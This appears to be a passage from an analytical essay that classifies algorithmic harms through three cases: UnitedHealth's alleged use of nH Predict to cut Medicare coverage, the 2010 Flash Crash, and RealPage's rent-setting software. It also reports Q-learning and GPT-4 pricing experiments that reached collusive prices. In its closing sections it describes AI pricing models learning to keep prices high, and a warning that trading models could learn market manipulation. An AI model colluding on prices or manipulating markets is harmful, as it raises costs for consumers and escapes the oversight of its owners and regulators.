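In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge John Tunheim let two of the seven claims proceed, one for breach of contract and one for breach of the duty of good faith that the law reads into contracts. Federal Medicare law barred the other five. A judge must assume at that stage that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so the ruling is not a finding against the company. UnitedHealth "denies any use of nH Predict", according to the order. Taken literally, this denial goes further than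 NaviHealth's statement that the tool is a guide, though it may mean only that UnitedHealth does not use the tool to decide coverage. After the ruling, the company called the allegations "unfounded", according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025).

The contract claim depends on a sentence in UnitedHealth's insurance documents promising that its clinical staff and physicians would make decisions about care. *AI in insurance coverage decisions* (Chipman and Graham, 2026) explains that this promise also helped the plaintiffs obtain internal records. In March 2026 a magistrate judge granted all or part of their requests in six of seven categories, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group,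 Inc* reports that the records include material on whether UnitedHealth designed the tool to override doctors' judgement.

By autumn 2026 the two sides were still preparing their evidence. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, UnitedHealth Group denied the central allegations and pleaded that it had acted reasonably, in good faith and within the law. The court had not yet certified a class, so the named plaintiffs could not represent other patients. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026) gave them until 14 October to disclose their expert witnesses.

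### Medicare's rule on algorithms

Since January 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers have had to consider each patient's individual circumstances when deciding whether care is necessary, and may not rely on software that ignores those circumstances. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, told Ross and Herman that an insurer may use an algorithm to help predict a length of stay. But the insurer can't end care based on that prediction alone, and a qualified clinician must reassess the patient first.

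This rule governs the final decision, but a staff target affects the case before it reaches the physician. If Margaret's case manager never asks for more time, the physician sees a file that recommends a denial. The physician may review it honestly and still not learn what the case manager would have written without the target. Ross and Herman report that a NaviHealth supervisor told staff in 2021 that one physician was not necessarily reading everything they submitted. The Senate staff recommend that CMS expand its rules to keep predictive tools from unduly influencing human reviewers, but a ban on judging staff by predicted stays would be more direct.

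### Misuse, accident or willful indifference

UnitedHealth is both the developer and the user. It owns the tool, its managers set the target, and its employees act on the output. If the allegations are true, nobody went against the developer's intent, so the harm is neither misuse nor misalignment under Google DeepMind's definitions.

This makes the category depend on who owns the software. Suppose NaviHealth had stayed independent and sold nH Predict to UnitedHealth with a manual that called it a guide. If UnitedHealth then enforced the estimates as deadlines, that would be misuse. Once UnitedHealth owns NaviHealth, the same enforcement no longer counts as misuse, though its effect on Margaret is the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's broader definition, unethical use of AI, avoids this problem because it doesn't mention the developer. It seems better for any tool whose owner is also its user.

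The harm was not an accident if managers knew that the target was cutting off coverage for people who still needed care, but it could be called one if they sincerely believed that patients were better off at home. That belief is plausible, because nursing homes have a long history of keeping patients longer than necessary for profit, and some studies cited in the Senate report found that Medicare Advantage patients did as well or better with less post-acute care. A manager who believed this and never checked who was being hurt would have caused an accident through negligence.

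Critch and Russell's Type 4, willful indifference, is closest to what the plaintiffs allege. In Critch and Russell's story, a company carries on despite its employees' complaints, and the reporting on NaviHealth describes much the same sequence. Staff reportedly objected in 2021 to denials for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics, and the company later set a target and tightened it.

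But the sequence alone doesn't prove indifference. A senior NaviHealth manager told STAT that the company was unaware of those complaints. If they never reached the people who chose the 1 percent figure, the case belongs in Type 3, "worse than expected". It could also have started there and become Type 4 once the right person read the complaints. Critch and Russell's tree asks what "the creators" expected, and in a large company some of them may have expected harm while others did not. (It also deals only with harm on the scale of a society. NaviHealth managed care for plans covering more than 15 million people, but nobody has measured how many it harmed.)

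The alleged harm is not structural by the single-actor test, because UnitedHealth could have dropped the target. The risk of similar harm is more structural, because every Medicare Advantage insurer gains from shorter stays. The Senate report describes an AI programme at CVS, a rival insurer, that aimed to reduce spending on nursing homes. CVS expected the programme to save more than $77 million over three years.

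### Whether to count the company and its predictor together

Setting aside what makes a group an agent, one could treat UnitedHealth's managers and nH Predict as a single system that seeks shorter stays at patients' expense. Neither could do this in the same way alone, because the tool only returns a date, and managers who wanted shorter stays would have trouble producing a plausible date for every patient without it.

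The former employees also describe a system that responded to obstacles as an agent would. If a patient stayed too long, supervisors asked why. If patients appealed, supervisors had case managers ask them for their reasons. One former case manager said that when a patient won an appeal, she had to request new medical records immediately so that the review could start again, and that another denial nearly always followed. NaviHealth explained repeat denials differently, saying that an obstacle to going home may have gone away or that the company may disagree with the outside reviewer.

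But the company may not have needed the predictor. Ross and Herman found separate NaviHealth rules, which required no forecast, that barred frontline staff from approving rehabilitation for most permanent nursing home residents. Those requests went to physicians, who usually refused them, according to one current and one former employee. NaviHealth disputed this and said that complex cases needed a physician. If UnitedHealth could restrict care just as well without nH Predict, the company is the misaligned party and nH Predict is one of several tools it uses. Treating the company and the tool as one agent also hides the disagreement inside NaviHealth, where some staff argued for longer stays, and makes it easier to forget that particular people chose the number.

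The combined view is still better for auditing or regulating the tool, because the alleged fault lies in how the target connects nH Predict to the physicians. Separate audits might find that the forecasts are decent and that every denial has a physician's signed decision. Looking at individuals is better for assigning blame. If the allegations are true, the combined system is misaligned with patients and with Medicare's coverage rules, but probably not with UnitedHealth's shareholders.

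### Telling indifference from carelessness

Some of the missing evidence is statistical. Coverage end dates should be spread out around the prediction if physicians judge each patient individually, but cluster on or just after the predicted day if the prediction drives the decision. In the second case, they should also cluster more tightly after the target fell from 3 to 1 percent. In 2026 two senators asked Humana, another insurer, for related figures, including the average stay before a termination notice and how soon a new notice follows a successful appeal. They sent similar letters to UnitedHealthcare and CVS, according to *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*, from the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal.

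Bunching would show that the tool influenced decisions, but careless managers could produce it as easily as indifferent ones. Telling them apart would require knowing how managers responded to signs of harm. Careful managers would have checked the predictions against patients' later outcomes, such as how many returned to hospital within a month. They could not have relied on the tool's accuracy, because a forecast used to end stays will look accurate. They would also have worried about stays that were too short, whereas the target, as STAT describes it, penalised only extra days.

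The most useful records would be those from when NaviHealth chose the 1 percent figure. If an analyst warned that it would end coverage for patients who were still recovering, but slowly, and managers adopted it anyway, that would be strong evidence of willful indifference. If nobody asked whether it would have that effect, that would look more like negligence. The lawsuit may reveal such records, but it could also end without establishing what managers knew. Breach of contract doesn't require intent to harm, so the plaintiffs might win by showing that UnitedHealth promised decisions by clinicians and let a tool make them.

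## The Flash Crash of 2010, which fits all three categories

If the allegations against UnitedHealth are true, one company is to blame, but the Flash Crash involved thousands of traders. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell about 5 percent in five minutes and then recovered almost as quickly, with no news to explain either movement. Investigators and scholars have blamed a mutual fund's selling program (an accident), a London trader who placed fake orders (misuse), and a market with too few buyers (a structural harm).

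### What happened between 2:32 and 3:08

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. One contract then represented a little over $50,000 of shares. Staff of the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), reconstructed the day in a joint report. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote it at length in *The Flash Crash*.

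Investors were already nervous about a possible Greek default, and the S&P 500 had fallen 3 percent that morning. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund group, which journalists later identified as Waddell & Reed, started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The sale was meant to protect the group against a fall in the shares it held. The program had to keep its sales at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly it completed the order.

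By 2:45 the selling algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts. In the five minutes before that, the E-mini fell 5.12 percent, from 1,113 to 1,056. Waiting buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the number at the start of the day. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where the E-mini trades, paused trading for five seconds. The price then began to rise, and by 3:08 it had nearly recovered.

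The prices of some individual shares moved more erratically. Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 by 2:50, and somebody paid almost $100,000 for a share of Apple. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 level. The exchanges later cancelled these trades, but an investor who had sold at half price had to accept the loss because the price had moved by less than 60 percent.

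### How trading volume sped up the selling

The fund's instruction used recent volume as a proxy for how much selling the market could absorb. This is usually sensible, because a busy market tends to have more buyers. But volume counts every trade, including trades between firms that plan to resell within seconds. According to the joint report, this created a feedback loop:

1. The program sold contracts to high-frequency traders, firms whose software trades very rapidly and avoids holding much at any time.
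2. Those firms resold the contracts, often to each other, because few other buyers were available. Euromoney's *Securities trading* calls this the "hot-potato" effect.
3. Each resale added to the trading volume.
4. The program sold 9 percent of the new, higher volume in the next minute, which gave the fast traders more contracts to pass around.

Some invented volumes show how quickly this can build up. Let $S_t$ be the number of contracts the program sells in minute $t$, and $V_t$ the total volume in that minute. Suppose that other trading always amounts to 10,000 contracts a minute, and that each contract the program sells changes hands $m$ times within the minute:

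$$S_t = 0.09\,V_{t-1}, \qquad V_t = 10{,}000 + m\,S_t$$

The program starts after a minute with a volume of 10,000.

| Minute | Program sells, $m = 1$ | Total volume, $m = 1$ | Program sells, $m = 10$ | Total volume, $m = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 10,900 | 900 | 19,000 |
| 2 | 981 | 10,981 | 1,710 | 27,100 |
| 3 | 988 | 10,988 | 2,439 | 34,390 |
| 4 | 989 | 10,989 | 3,095 | 40,951 |

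If the first buyer keeps each contract, the program settles at about 989 sales a minute. If each contract changes hands ten times, the program is selling more than three times as fast by the fourth minute, even though no new lasting buyers have arrived, and it eventually levels off at 9,000 sales a minute. If each contract changes hands twelve times, sales grow without limit, because each sale leads to more than one further sale ($0.09 \times 12 = 1.08$).

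Kirilenko and colleagues' trading records fit the first steps of this account. They identified the 16 most active accounts that bought and sold all day while holding little. These accounts made up 29 percent of trading on 6 May but never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them. Their trading pattern did not change significantly as prices fell, so they were probably treating the fund's contracts as they treated everyone else's. (The joint report drew on an early version of this research, so the two are not independent.)

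The loop explains why the selling accelerated, but not why prices recovered when they did. The program finished at 2:51, so it sold its last 40,000 contracts in about six minutes, much faster than the first 35,000, while the price was rising. *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes* (Kyle and Obizhaeva, 2023) proposes that traders who notice very fast selling suspect that somebody knows bad news, so prices collapse immediately. When no bad news arrives, prices rebound even if the selling continues.

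### The order as an accident

Nobody at the fund group had any reason to want a crash, because the group was selling during one. *The flash crash* (Menkveld and Yueshen, 2019) shows that such an event can be extremely costly for a large seller. Although the program was agentic, in that it placed its own orders, its fault was familiar. It followed its instructions correctly, but they left out something its owners cared about.

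The main evidence against the order is its speed. It took about 20 minutes, whereas two orders of similar size in earlier months had taken five and six hours. A price floor would have stopped the program during the fall, and a minimum execution time would have slowed it down. Leaving out both looks negligent, or reckless if somebody at the fund group considered the danger and went ahead.

Many traders doubted that the order was large enough to matter. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* reported that about 250 firms had traded E-minis between 2 and 3 p.m., and by Kyle and Obizhaeva's figures, the order was less than 4 percent of the E-mini's average daily volume. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the fund never placed orders that would trade immediately against waiting buyers. Menkveld and Yueshen, who obtained the fund's own trading data, found that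 about half of its orders were market orders, which do trade immediately.

Kyle and Obizhaeva estimated how far an order of this size should move prices. The conventional method, which assumes that selling 1 percent of the market lowers prices by 1 percent, predicts a fall of 0.03 percent. Their own method, which allows for how quickly trading happens in busy markets, predicts 0.61 percent, still far below the actual 5.12 percent. They suggest that the speed of the selling explains the rest. The fund sold about fifteen times faster than usual, and if the temporary effect on prices grows in proportion to speed, the predicted fall is about 9 percent. The order could therefore have been enough to cause the crash, but the estimates vary too widely to show how much it contributed.

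### Sarao's fake orders as misuse

Five years after the crash, US authorities added a second cause: spoofing by Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London. According to The National's *British flash crash trader sentenced to home incarceration for one year*, he used NAVTrader, a program he had designed, to place huge sell orders and quickly cancel them. Other traders see such orders, expect the price to fall and sell, and the spoofer profits from the movement. Sarao made nearly a million dollars on the day of the crash, according to The London Economic.

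Police arrested him in April 2015, and he initially faced 22 criminal counts with a combined maximum sentence of 380 years. In November 2016 he pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud, as Fortune's *‘Flash Crash’ Trader Pleads Guilty to Fraud* (2016) reported, and agreed to forfeit $12.9 million. He had spent four months in a London jail, and in January 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to a year of home detention. Prosecutors had asked for leniency because he had helped them identify other cheats, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

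Sarao's conviction establishes that he deceived other traders, but it is weak evidence that he caused the crash. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, tested whether he did, using records of the E-mini order book, the list of waiting offers to buy and sell. The government alleged that Sarao's program typically added 600 contracts at each of four price levels, from the fourth-best to the seventh-best selling price. On 6 May, there were unusually many sell orders at those levels and deeper. But across 34 sample days, an extra 2,400 contracts there predicted a fall of at most 0.0135 basis points (hundredths of a percent) over the next five seconds, while the E-mini fell about 500 basis points in the crash.

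Even that tiny effect was statistically significant only when the sample included the day of the crash. We would expect this if Sarao was spoofing heavily on a day when prices fell for other reasons. The order book had also been lopsided on several days in late April and early May without a crash. Aldrich and colleagues conclude that the crash would probably have happened without him. They can't rule out that some trading programs reacted to orders deep in the book, because nobody outside the firms knows how those programs worked.

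Sarao intended to push prices slightly in his favour, and the people he tricked were clearly victims of misuse. But Aldrich and colleagues argue that neither he nor anyone else could have foreseen a crash. If his orders did help to cause it, his part in it would be close to a pure accident, although the orders were illegal.

### Too few buyers as a structural cause

As prices fell, long-term investors sold roughly 30,000 more contracts than they bought. Kirilenko and colleagues compare this with the combined holdings of the firms that trade in and out all day, which never exceeded 6,000 contracts. These firms therefore had to pass most of the contracts on. Shortly before the pause, the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and prices fell further. Each of these firms had good reason to limit its holdings, and none had a duty to keep buying.

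Most of the remaining contracts went to traders who were probably engaged in arbitrage, which means buying something where it is cheap and selling it, or a close equivalent, where it is more expensive. Arbitrage lets a seller in one market reach buyers in others, but it also spreads selling pressure to those markets. Menkveld and Yueshen present suggestive evidence that it broke down during the crash, leaving the fund with only the buyers in its own market. According to a summary of the study in INSEAD Knowledge, prices stopped matching across trading venues just before the crash, and the first shares affected were the first to crash. The breakdown came about a minute before the pause, so it may have deepened the fall but could not have started it.

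US shares also traded on many competing venues. Madhavan (2012), in *Exchange Traded Funds Market Structure and the Flash Crash*, found that this fragmentation helps explain the most extreme price movements. Aldrich and colleagues noticed that reports of some trades began arriving later and later at about the time the crash started. The delay may have led traders to withdraw because they no longer trusted the prices on their screens, or the rapid trading may have caused the delay.

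These findings are the best support for the structural explanation and for the conclusion of *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a CFTC commissioner's statement on the joint report, that there was "no one culprit". Critch and Russell likewise use the crash as an example of diffusion of responsibility.

### Who could have prevented it

The crash looks like an accident by the single-actor test, because the fund group could probably have prevented it by selling over five hours, as it had before. The crash would probably still have happened without Sarao, so his misuse may not have been a cause. If any one high-frequency firm had stayed away, fifteen others would still have been doing the same thing. But the CME could have paused trading sooner, and as the only exchange for the E-mini, it was in the same position as the company whose route planner every driver uses.

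These answers are shaky, because no cause seems to have been enough by itself. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a crash needs 10 points of pressure. The fund's order adds 4 points and Sarao's fake orders add 2, and the condition of the market adds a number that varies from day to day. (Two points is generous to the government's case.)

| Points from the market's condition | Total | Without the fund | Without Sarao | Who could have prevented the crash alone |
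|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11 | 7 | 9 | Either of them |
| 6 | 12 | 8 | 10 | Only the fund |
| 8 | 14 | 10 | 12 | Neither of them |

The fund and Sarao do the same things in every row, and no single cause reaches 10. Yet the crash is both an accident and misuse in the first row, only an accident in the second, and structural in the third. In the third row, the crash would still have happened if either one had stayed out, but not if both had. Applying the test requires knowing how close the market was to the threshold, which nobody can measure. Real causes may also multiply each other's effects instead of adding up, which would make them even harder to separate.

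The test can also lead us to blame too many people. Aldrich and colleagues suggest that the market may have been so close to a critical point that any of millions of actions could have set off the fall. If so, thousands of traders who did nothing unusual could each have prevented the crash by acting slightly differently. It would be absurd to call the crash an accident for which all of them were responsible.

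It is more useful to ask how much each change would have reduced the risk of a crash. *A High-Frequency Model for Analyzing the 2010 Flash Crash and Mini Crash* simulated the day many times and found that the size of the fall depended on the selling program's share of volume, the limit on market makers' holdings, and how often longer-term investors traded. The fund controlled only the first of these. A more cautious order would probably have done the most to prevent this crash, but the other two conditions would have remained when the next large seller arrived. Removing Sarao would have changed very little, although he was the only one of these parties convicted of a crime.

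### Safeguards since 2010, and AI trading

Congress and regulators responded to all three explanations. Congress made spoofing an explicit offence in July 2010, two months after the crash. Regulators introduced temporary circuit breakers that paused trading in an individual share when its price moved too far. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee then made 14 suggestions, including keeping the pauses in a revised form. A permanent system called "limit up-limit down" has since replaced the temporary circuit breakers. It blocks trades outside a moving band of prices and pauses trading if the price stays at the edge of the band.

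A trading pause works even if no one knows whether a careless order, fraud or a shortage of buyers caused the crash. People usually credit the five-second pause in 2010 with the recovery, but Aldrich and colleagues doubt that it fully restored the market. The normal link between futures and share prices did not return until about 2:55 p.m., and the largest price gaps between the E-mini and a fund tracking the same index appeared after the pause.

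Madhavan expected the reforms to reduce the danger without removing it. Sudden crashes and spikes have continued in other markets, including US government bonds in October 2014 and the pound in October 2016.

The fund's program followed a rule that somebody had written, but newer trading software may learn its own strategy. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms using similar AI models could take similar positions and all sell at once in a crisis. This would repeat the structural problem of 2010, with less variety among the traders. The committee also said that a model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. Such a model could manipulate the market, as Sarao did, without anyone having told it to.

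## Rent-setting software and prices that rise without an agreement

The Flash Crash lasted 36 minutes, but software can also push prices up slowly, so that nothing seems to go wrong on any particular day. RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords, and by its own estimate it has at least 80 percent of the US market for such software. In August 2024 the US Department of Justice and several states sued the company, alleging that it helped competing landlords keep rents high. RealPage denied this and settled the federal government's case before trial.

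### How the software recommended a rent

Most of the public detail comes from the amended complaint, the Department of Justice's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025). It consists of allegations, though many of them quote RealPage's own documents. It describes two products, YieldStar and its successor AI Revenue Management (AIRM), which worked in much the same way:

1. Every night the software collected landlords' private records, including signed rents, discounts, renewals and the dates when leases would end. About 3 million apartments used the two products, but RealPage could also draw on records from its other software, which covered more than 16 million.
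2. For each floor plan, it picked similar apartments nearby and worked out the lowest and highest rents among them.
3. It forecast whether the building would fill, and estimated how many tenants the landlord would lose at each higher rent.
4. It recommended a rent. If the neighbours' rents had risen, it recommended an increase even for a building that was filling as planned.
5. The property manager accepted the recommendation, kept the previous day's rent or entered a different one.

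Anyone can look up a competitor's advertised rents, but not what its tenants pay after discounts or how many of its leases end in June.

RealPage also added rules it called guardrails. The software never recommended a rent below the lowest in the comparison group, though it could recommend one above the highest. If the software predicted too little demand to fill a building, a "revenue protection" mode lowered its target number of leases instead of cutting the rent.

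Three invented buildings show how the floor could matter. Each charges $1,500, each is in the others' comparison group, and all three use the software. Demand then falls, and competition would normally bring the rent down to $1,400. The software can't recommend less than $1,500 to any of them, because $1,500 is the lowest rent the other two charge. If one manager ignores the recommendation and charges $1,450, the floor for the other two falls to $1,450 as well. (The real floor was a smoothed figure, and the comparison group could include buildings without the software, so it would have been less rigid than this.)

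High rents depended on managers accepting the software's recommendations. According to the complaint, RealPage made accepting them easier than refusing. A manager could accept many recommendations at once but had to give a written reason for each refusal. If a RealPage adviser disagreed with the reason, the dispute went to the manager's superior. Landlords could also turn on automatic acceptance, which by default approved changes of up to 3 percent a day and 8 percent a week.

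### The complaint and RealPage's defence

The department alleged that RealPage and landlords illegally agreed both to share sensitive data and to use the software to align their prices, and that RealPage used the data to monopolise the market for such software. In January 2025 it added six large landlords as defendants. The complaint quotes a RealPage executive who saw a "greater good in everybody succeeding", and a potential client who called using other subscribers' private data "classic price fixing".

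Some landlords also allegedly spoke to each other directly. In September 2020, a director at Camden asked a counterpart at Greystar, a competitor, how much it had raised rents on renewal. Greystar's director answered and described how the company planned to approach pricing in the next quarter. In April 2020, more than 100 people had joined a video call where landlords discussed pricing and renewals. The software could have aligned rents without these conversations, but they make it harder to believe that every landlord took part unwittingly.

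RealPage called the department's claims "devoid of merit" (Fortune, 2024). In a statement issued two months before the suit, RealPage (2024) blamed high rents mainly on a shortage of housing. It said its customers set their own rents and were never punished for refusing a recommendation, which could be to raise the rent, lower it or leave it alone. It also said that its software never recommended keeping apartments empty, and that buildings using it had lower vacancy rates than the national average. The claim about empty apartments is compatible with the complaint's description of revenue protection, because a landlord who follows the software may offer every apartment for rent and still fill fewer of them at the higher rent.

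The two sides also disagreed about how often landlords followed the recommendations. RealPage put the figure for new leases below 50 percent, while the attorney general of Washington, D.C., put it above 90 percent, according to Multifamily Dive. The rate depends on how close a price must be to the recommendation to count as following it. According to the Department of Justice, 40 to 50 percent of final prices between 2017 and mid-2023 were within 1 percent of the recommendation, nearly 60 percent were within 2.5 percent, and more than 85 percent were within 5 percent.

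The last figure can overstate the software's influence. On a rent of $2,000, 5 percent is $100, so a manager who ignored a recommended increase of $60 and kept the old rent would still count as close to the recommendation. The 1 percent figure can understate that influence, because it leaves out a manager who would have cut the rent by $100 but cut it by only $30 after seeing the recommendation. Measuring the influence would require knowing what managers would have charged without the software.

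### The settlement and the new state laws

The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains the settlement with RealPage that the department proposed in November 2025. Under the central term, RealPage may no longer use competing landlords' private data to calculate a rent, with narrow exceptions. It may still train its model on some private data if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases. A model trained on old leases can learn how renters usually respond to an increase without learning the rents in competitors' latest leases.

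The terms also require the guardrails to be symmetric. If rents can go 5 percent above the top of the comparison range, for example, they must be able to go 5 percent below the bottom. The landlord has to choose the percentage. RealPage may not artificially reduce the number of leases the software aims for, or reward landlords for accepting recommendations. A monitor will check compliance for three years, and the judgment lasts up to seven years. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, data more than three months old was unlikely to raise concerns under federal guidance withdrawn in 2023, so the 12-month limit is much stricter.

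In its settlement with the Justice Department, RealPage paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing (Rico, 2025, *Deal emerges from antitrust lawsuit that alleged landlords used pricing software*). A federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). Several states are still pursuing their own claims, and they disagree with RealPage about whether the federal deal ended those claims (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*). A judge has cancelled the March 2027 date for Washington, D.C.'s jury trial (Law360, *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*).

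Many landlords, by contrast, have agreed to pay renters. A court has approved class settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The official settlement site, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, lists the landlords that settled, all of which deny wrongdoing. RealPage is not among those that settled.

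California and New York both passed laws on pricing software in October 2025. New York's law took effect that December and covers rental housing. It applies to software that gathers information, public or not, from two or more landlords and recommends rents, and it covers landlords who act knowingly or with reckless disregard. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, covers every industry. It forbids businesses to use or distribute a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or to coerce another business into adopting the algorithm's price. Both laws go further than the federal settlement, which still allows RealPage to calculate rents from public data.

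### How much rents rose

According to ProPublica, whose 2022 investigation prompted the first lawsuits, prosecutors said one landlord had raised rents by more than 25 percent within 11 months of adopting the software. The landlord might have raised rents anyway, so the increase alone doesn't show the software's effect. Estimating that effect requires comparing actual rents with what landlords would have charged without coordination.

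*Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2024) identified which US property managers had adopted pricing software and compared their buildings' rents with those of other buildings in the same markets between 2005 and 2019. Landlords using the software raised rents more in good times and cut them more in bad times, which suggests that it helped them respond to demand. But rents were higher in markets where more buildings used the software, even in buildings without it. An economic model in which users of the software priced jointly fitted the rents better than one in which each landlord maximised its own profit, and implied that coordination added about $25 a month to the rent of an apartment priced by the software.

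The White House Council of Economic Advisers (2024), in *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing*, estimated a higher figure, an average of $70 a month and $3.8 billion in total for 2023. It too used an economic model to compare coordinated rents with independent ones. Both figures depend on each model's assumption about how easily tenants can move elsewhere. Calder-Wang and Kim's data also end before RealPage launched AIRM in 2020, so their estimate mostly concerns older software.

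### Two programs that learned to keep prices high

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) tested whether prices could rise in the same way if each firm had its own software and shared no private data. They simulated two firms selling similar products, each with a simple learning program that set its price. Neither program had instructions to cooperate, a way to send messages or any knowledge of the market. Each could see only the prices in the previous round and its own profit.

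Customers in the simulation could buy from either firm or buy nothing. Each unit cost 1 to make, and firm 1's share of customers was

$$q_1 = \frac{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25} + e^{(2-p_2)/0.25} + 1}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two prices. If each firm chooses its best price given the other's, both charge about 1.47. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.92 for each product. Calvano and colleagues measured where the programs ended up between these two outcomes:

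$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{\pi} - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}$$

Here $\bar{\pi}$ is the average profit per firm after the programs have settled, $\pi^N$ is the profit under competition and $\pi^M$ is the profit under monopoly. A value of 0 means full competition, and 1 means the firms earn monopoly profits.

The programs used Q-learning, a standard method of learning by trial and error. Each kept a table with one entry for every combination of last round's prices and a possible next price. The entry estimated the present and future profit from choosing that next price after those prices. With 15 prices to choose from, the table had 3,375 entries. At first a program chose mostly at random. After every round it adjusted the entry for the price it had just chosen, using the profit it had made and its highest estimate for the next round. Over time it chose the price with the highest estimate more and more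 often.

In most settings, $\Delta$ ended up between 0.7 and 0.9. It was about 0.85 in the main two-firm experiment, 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four.

High prices alone don't show that the programs had learned to cooperate, because the programs might have failed to learn that undercutting is profitable. Calvano and colleagues therefore waited until prices had settled and forced one program to cut its price for a single round. In the next round, the other program cut its price and the first kept its price low. Over the following rounds, both raised their prices to near where they had settled before the cut.

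The profits implied by the demand formula show why this response can deter undercutting:

| Situation | Firm 1's price | Firm 2's price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1.47 | 1.47 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| Monopoly prices | 1.92 | 1.92 | 0.337 | 0.337 |
| Firm 1 undercuts | 1.66 | 1.92 | 0.412 | 0.201 |

Firm 1 gains about 0.07 for one round by undercutting, but loses about 0.11 if both firms then spend even one round at competitive prices. The programs weighted profit in the next round at 95 percent of current profit, which reduces the loss only slightly, so the price cut is unprofitable. When Calvano and colleagues reduced the weight on future profits, prices fell, as one would expect if the prospect of retaliation was keeping them high.

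### Whether this happens in real markets

*Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) examined how the algorithm worked and concluded that there was no immediate reason for alarm. The programs typically needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle, which would take centuries for a firm that changed its price once a day. A firm could train its program in a simulation first, but it would then have to predict how its competitors' programs would behave.

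The result also depends on how the programs learn. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Design on Pricing*, Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2024) let programs calculate after each round what they would have earned at other prices, and prices came out much closer to competitive levels. Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov (2024) argue in *Collusion by Mistake* that high prices can come from programs exploring too little, so they never discover the gains from undercutting. Customers would pay the same high prices whatever the cause, but if the cause is too little exploration, the effect might disappear as firms buy better software.

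Language models can arrive at high prices without the long training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 set prices for competing firms in a similar simulated market. Within a few hundred rounds, prices were well above the competitive level, and small changes in the wording of GPT-4's instructions affected how high they rose.

Sellers may not need to threaten retaliation to keep prices high. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2025) proves that prices close to monopoly can arise when one seller uses a common kind of learning algorithm and a second seller then chooses its best strategy against it, even though neither strategy threatens to punish the other. A regulator who searched pricing software for retaliation could therefore find none while prices were well above the competitive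 level.

The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used sudden changes in how stations set prices to infer which ones used pricing software. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both had apparently adopted the software. This fits the experiments, but it doesn't show whether separate programs learned to keep prices high or the stations had bought software from the same supplier.

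### One shared optimizer or many separate ones

RealPage's software served many landlords, whereas each program in the experiment served one firm. The operator of an optimizer shared by many target-setters could raise prices by telling it to maximise their joint profit. In the experiment's market, that optimizer would charge 1.92 immediately, without any learning or retaliation.

But sharing an optimizer doesn't by itself raise prices above the competitive level. If the optimizer chose each firm's best price assuming the other firm's price would stay the same, it would arrive at the competitive price of 1.47. This matters for RealPage because each landlord wanted revenue for its own buildings, and the complaint's allegations don't depend on a formula that adds up all landlords' revenue.

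Rules that make prices follow each other can also raise prices without an agreement. Suppose the software recommends that each building match any change in its neighbours' rents, and every landlord accepts. A landlord who raises the rent then loses only the tenants who leave the area or move in with family, because the building next door has become more expensive too. With perfect matching, the most profitable price for each firm is 1.92, the monopoly price, even though each maximises only its own profit. RealPage's software allegedly followed a weaker rule, since it adjusted rents to keep a building's place in the market and landlords often didn't charge the rent it recommended. How much this raised rents is an empirical question.

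The two mechanisms need different remedies. With a shared optimizer, there is one company to sue and one set of rules to rewrite, but if firms use separate programs, a regulator might inspect each one and find only an instruction to maximise its owner's profit. US antitrust law is also much weaker against separate programs, because it generally bans agreements to raise prices, and firms that only watch and follow each other's prices have made no agreement.

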